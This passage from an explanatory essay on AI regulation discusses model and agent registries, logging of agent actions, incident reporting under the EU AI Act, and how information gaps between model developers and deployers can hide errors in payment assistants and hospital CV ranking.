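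Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. This would give foreign developers a reason to register, and the government would not have to find every sale itself. If the government later suspended a registration, buyers would have to stop using the model. Their software could enforce this by checking the register before each request.

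The suspension would cut off companies' access to a model they use over the internet. A hospital and a games company could lose the same model at the same time, so a regulator might hesitate to suspend it until the evidence was overwhelming. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for internal use should also have to check the register. Requiring this would cover honest users such as hospitals, but fraudsters would still evade it.

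Hadfield also wants a system for registering and identifying agents. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. A company like Railway could use an agent's registration to find out whom to contact when a strange request arrives. The registration wouldn't show whether the request was a mistake, and a label such as "trusted" might make people check less carefully.

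Enforcement requires a log of what the agent did. If the software firm recorded the request, the payee the assistant chose and any approval, an investigator could see whether the fault began with the owner's wording or the model's choice. Keeping the bank's record as well would make it harder for one company to misrepresent what happened.

The most valuable reports may be about small errors that look like bad luck. Suppose 1,000 shops use the assistant, each makes 200 payments a month, and the assistant chooses the wrong payee once in every 2,000 payments. It would make 100 mistakes a month, but a typical shop would see only one every ten months. The owner may blame a confusing company name and forget about it. The developer could recognise the pattern within weeks if the shops reported mistakes to the software firm and the firm passed the reports on.

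The EU AI Act covers only part of this chain. Once its high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to tell a system's provider about serious incidents, and the provider will have to investigate. Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers of high-risk systems have no specific duty to report what the investigation found. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body could pool the information that companies already collect under the Act. These reports would still not cover a payment to the wrong tiler.

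One company's duty can depend heavily on another's knowledge, as with the hospital that ranks applicants for nursing posts. The hospital's recruiters must oversee the ranking, and the software's provider must design the product so that the recruiters can notice problems. If the model's developer released an update that made the model give less weight to the later pages of long documents, applicants who describe their night-shift experience on page three would start to fall down the list.

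A recruiter who sees only the finished ranking has no particular reason to be suspicious. The provider tested the software with the old version of the model and may not know what changed. The developer might have seen the weakness in its own tests but doesn't know that a hospital is using the model to read CVs. Gardhouse and colleagues think the information the Act requires from model developers isn't detailed enough for the provider to meet its oversight duties. The provider could have learned what to test from one sentence about long documents in the developer's update notes, before the hospital ranked any more nurses.
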